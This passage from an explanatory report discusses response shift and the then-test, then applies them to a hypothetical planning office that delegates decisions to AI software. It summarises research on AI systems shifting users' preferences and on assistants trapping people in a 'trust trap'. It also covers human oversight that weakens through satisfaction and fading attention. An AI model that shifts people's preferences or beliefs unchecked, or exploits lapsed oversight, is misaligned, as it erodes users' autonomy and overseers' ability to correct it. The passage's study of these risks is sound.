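George Howard and colleagues proposed the "then-test" to correct for response shift, as Vanier and colleagues recount. People rate their present state and immediately afterwards re-rate their earlier state. They presumably use the same standard for both ratings, so the difference should show how much their state has changed. The gap between the re-rating and the original rating should show how far their standard has moved. However, the test relies on people's memory of their earlier state, which has its own difficulties.

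Marmura, Getgood and Bryant (2026), in *Does Recalibration Response Shift Alter Perceived Treatment Effects in Patient-Reported Outcomes*, used this test with 171 people who had knee ligament surgery. On average, patients rated their symptoms at 64 out of 100 before the operation and 79 a year after it, where 100 is best, an improvement of 15 points. But when they looked back after that year, they re-rated their state before the operation at 49, which doubles the improvement to 30 points. Across all the scales, the average shift was between 3 and 18 points.

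Some of that shift is probably bad memory, and Marmura and colleagues acknowledge that no valid method separates the two. Taminiau-Bloem, Schwartz and colleagues (2015), in *Using a retrospective pretest instead of a conventional pretest is replacing biases*, asked 24 cancer patients to think aloud while answering. Patients considered the same period and described their condition in the same way as they had originally in only 60 of 162 re-ratings. One man, asked about the week before his first interview, described his life before the diagnosis. Patients' standards of comparison also differed more often between the two ratings they gave on the same day than between the ratings they gave weeks apart.

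Recall errors vary between studies. *Breast cancer survivors' recollection of their quality of life* found that, on seven of ten scales, women remembered their earlier state as worse than they had reported at the time. In *Agreement between retrospectively and contemporaneously collected patient-reported outcome measures*, hip and knee patients' recollections closely matched their original reports.

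For the planning office, the method chosen can decide the result. These figures use the invented scores.

| How the office measures the change from D0 to D3 | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| E0's forecast | 20 − 50 | −30 |
| Ratings that people gave at the time | 75 − 50 | +25 |
| Then-test in D3 | 75 − 20 | +55 |

The then-test gives D3 its best result. Even with perfect memories, it would only apply E3's standard to both conditions, and the dispute is about whether to trust that standard. Showing E3 the old records may not settle the dispute either. Marmura and colleagues describe earlier interviews in which patients who saw their original scores didn't accept them as the truth, explaining that their frame of reference had changed.

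### Checks that an office could run

E0 could write down before D1 what would count as failure. For example, it might set a limit on how many decisions an independent officer would reverse, and on how long an applicant waits to speak to a person. Later officers could still relax these limits, but they would have to do it openly.

Written criteria work better alongside fixed examples. In a study of Chatbot Arena, 17 of 18 frequently judged models seemed to be getting worse, although none had changed. Subtracting the general drift, estimated from votes on other unchanged models, cut the average monthly rise in rejections from 1.40 points to 0.19. A planning office could likewise have its officers rescore the same old cases every year. If the bad decisions get higher scores, the officers have become more lenient.

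The office risks locking in a mistake. E0 might require a site visit for every application, and officers might keep making visits long after good aerial photographs had made most of them pointless. E0 will also leave out whatever the office took for granted. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* recommends reporting a fixed-standard measure next to a current one, since people's needs may really have changed. The office could then revise its criteria as long as it recorded the reasons and kept the old version. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) similarly proposes that public agencies using AI state in advance how they will detect drift and what will trigger a review, and that they keep a log of changes. The proposal covers drift in the AI system, so a council would also have to log changes in its own standards.

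The office also needs measures that don't depend on whether people are pleased. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) warns that interactions people find helpful or satisfying can weaken the scepticism that oversight requires. Inspectors could re-decide a random sample of cases without seeing the software's answers. If the inspectors were still in practice, this would reveal a fall in quality that satisfied officers had missed. But an office may come to treat whatever it measures as the whole of quality. The same paper reports that experienced developers assume code is correct if it passes its tests. Similarly, an office that only counts errors could overlook whether applicants have anyone to hold responsible.

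A panel from a council that hasn't delegated could notice changes in skill and preferences that insiders no longer see. But its members may be bad at imagining D3. In the *Failures in Forecasting* experiment, fresh people greatly overestimated how willing tired workers would be to keep working, and tired people underestimated the willingness of fresh ones. The panel will therefore be better at judging finished decisions than at imagining work in D3. It may also share the office's drift, because people's expectations can change even if they don't use the office's software. Newcomers to Chatbot Arena, for example, arrived with harsher standards.

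Regular unaided work protects the skill. If every officer decided a few cases a month without the software, the office would keep some competent judges and could compare D0 with D3 directly. This would probably help more than having them review more samples. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) notes that people's attention fades when they monitor systems that rarely fail. It also cites a 2022 survey of 41 government policies on human oversight of algorithms, which concluded that people largely can't do what such policies require.

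Unaided work is easy to cut when the office is busy. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), one AI user said that their coding skills were "getting rusty", and another said that people who don't use AI fall behind. If officers practise too little, their poor results will look like proof that the software should decide everything. But practice may also preserve their prejudice in favour of deciding cases by hand, along with their skill.

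Finally, the office could review the whole path before any step that would be hard to undo, comparing the proposed condition with D0 as well as with the present one. This would detect losses too small to matter in any single vote. But the reviewers would still judge by their present standard, even if they had E0's recorded answers.

*AI Finds A Way* (2026) suggests regularly asking the people whom AI affects for their preferences, by voting or other means, and updating the AI's behaviour to match. That would give applicants as well as officers a say. But if each round replaces the last, the AI will follow people's standards however they change. Repeating the comparison between D0 and D3 in every round, and publishing the earlier answers, would at least make those changes visible.

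### Limits on how far AI may change people

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, want to regulate the change in preferences itself, and propose five constraints on an AI system that influences its users. The users' immediate wants should not persistently conflict with their deeper values, and they should endorse how their preferences changed when they look back. The system should limit how far it shifts their preferences, avoid making their factual beliefs less accurate, and keep their options open when it is unsure what they want.

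The demand for endorsement rules out little in the planning office, because Kanwal and Tran judge the path by the preferences people have at the end. The path is acceptable under E3, so it passes. The constraint on beliefs is more useful, since it would rule out a system that leaves reviewers believing the error rate is 4% when it is 10%. The requirement to keep options open would count against D3 if nobody could then go back to deciding cases.

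The limit on influence depends on a baseline, which is how people's preferences would have developed under some reference policy, such as minimal intervention. Kanwal and Tran measure how far people's actual preferences are from this baseline at each time, and cap both that distance and its sum over the whole period.

The invented scores show why the baseline matters. We treat the score each group gives D3 as a rough measure of its preferences and assume that officers who never delegated would have kept E0's score of 20.

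| Evaluator | Score for D3 | Distance from E0 | Distance from the previous group |
|---|---|---|---|
| E1 | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| E2 | 70 | 50 | 30 |
| E3 | 75 | 55 | 5 |

With a cap of 30, measuring from a fixed baseline triggers the alarm at E2. If the office resets the baseline at every vote, no change exceeds 30 and the whole path passes.

Yet the alarm would also go off if E2 had learned that the software was better than people, because the cap measures how far preferences have moved, not whether the change was justified. Kanwal and Tran accept that somebody must still decide which changes count as improvements, and that a baseline without intervention is a poor guide if people's existing preferences are harmful.

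Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, worry about the opposite mistake. In their mathematical model, each person has an AI assistant that learns the person's past values and pulls the person back towards them. When circumstances change, a strong pull keeps people attached to values that no longer suit their surroundings. They also describe a "trust trap", in which people use an assistant more when it agrees with them, so the two can keep agreeing while both become poorly suited to their surroundings.

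Their remedy is to weaken the pull when a person's values are far from what the surroundings reward, and to restore it once the person has caught up. In the planning office, this would stop software from holding officers to E0's site visits indefinitely.

But in the model, the right direction of change is whatever the surroundings reward. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that it therefore can't distinguish useful adaptation from harmful drift, such as the erosion of human rights protections, and that holding on to older values may sometimes protect people. If neighbouring councils all moved to D3 and the government began to reward fast decisions, an assistant built on this model would hold less firmly to E0's standard, whether or not E0 had been right.
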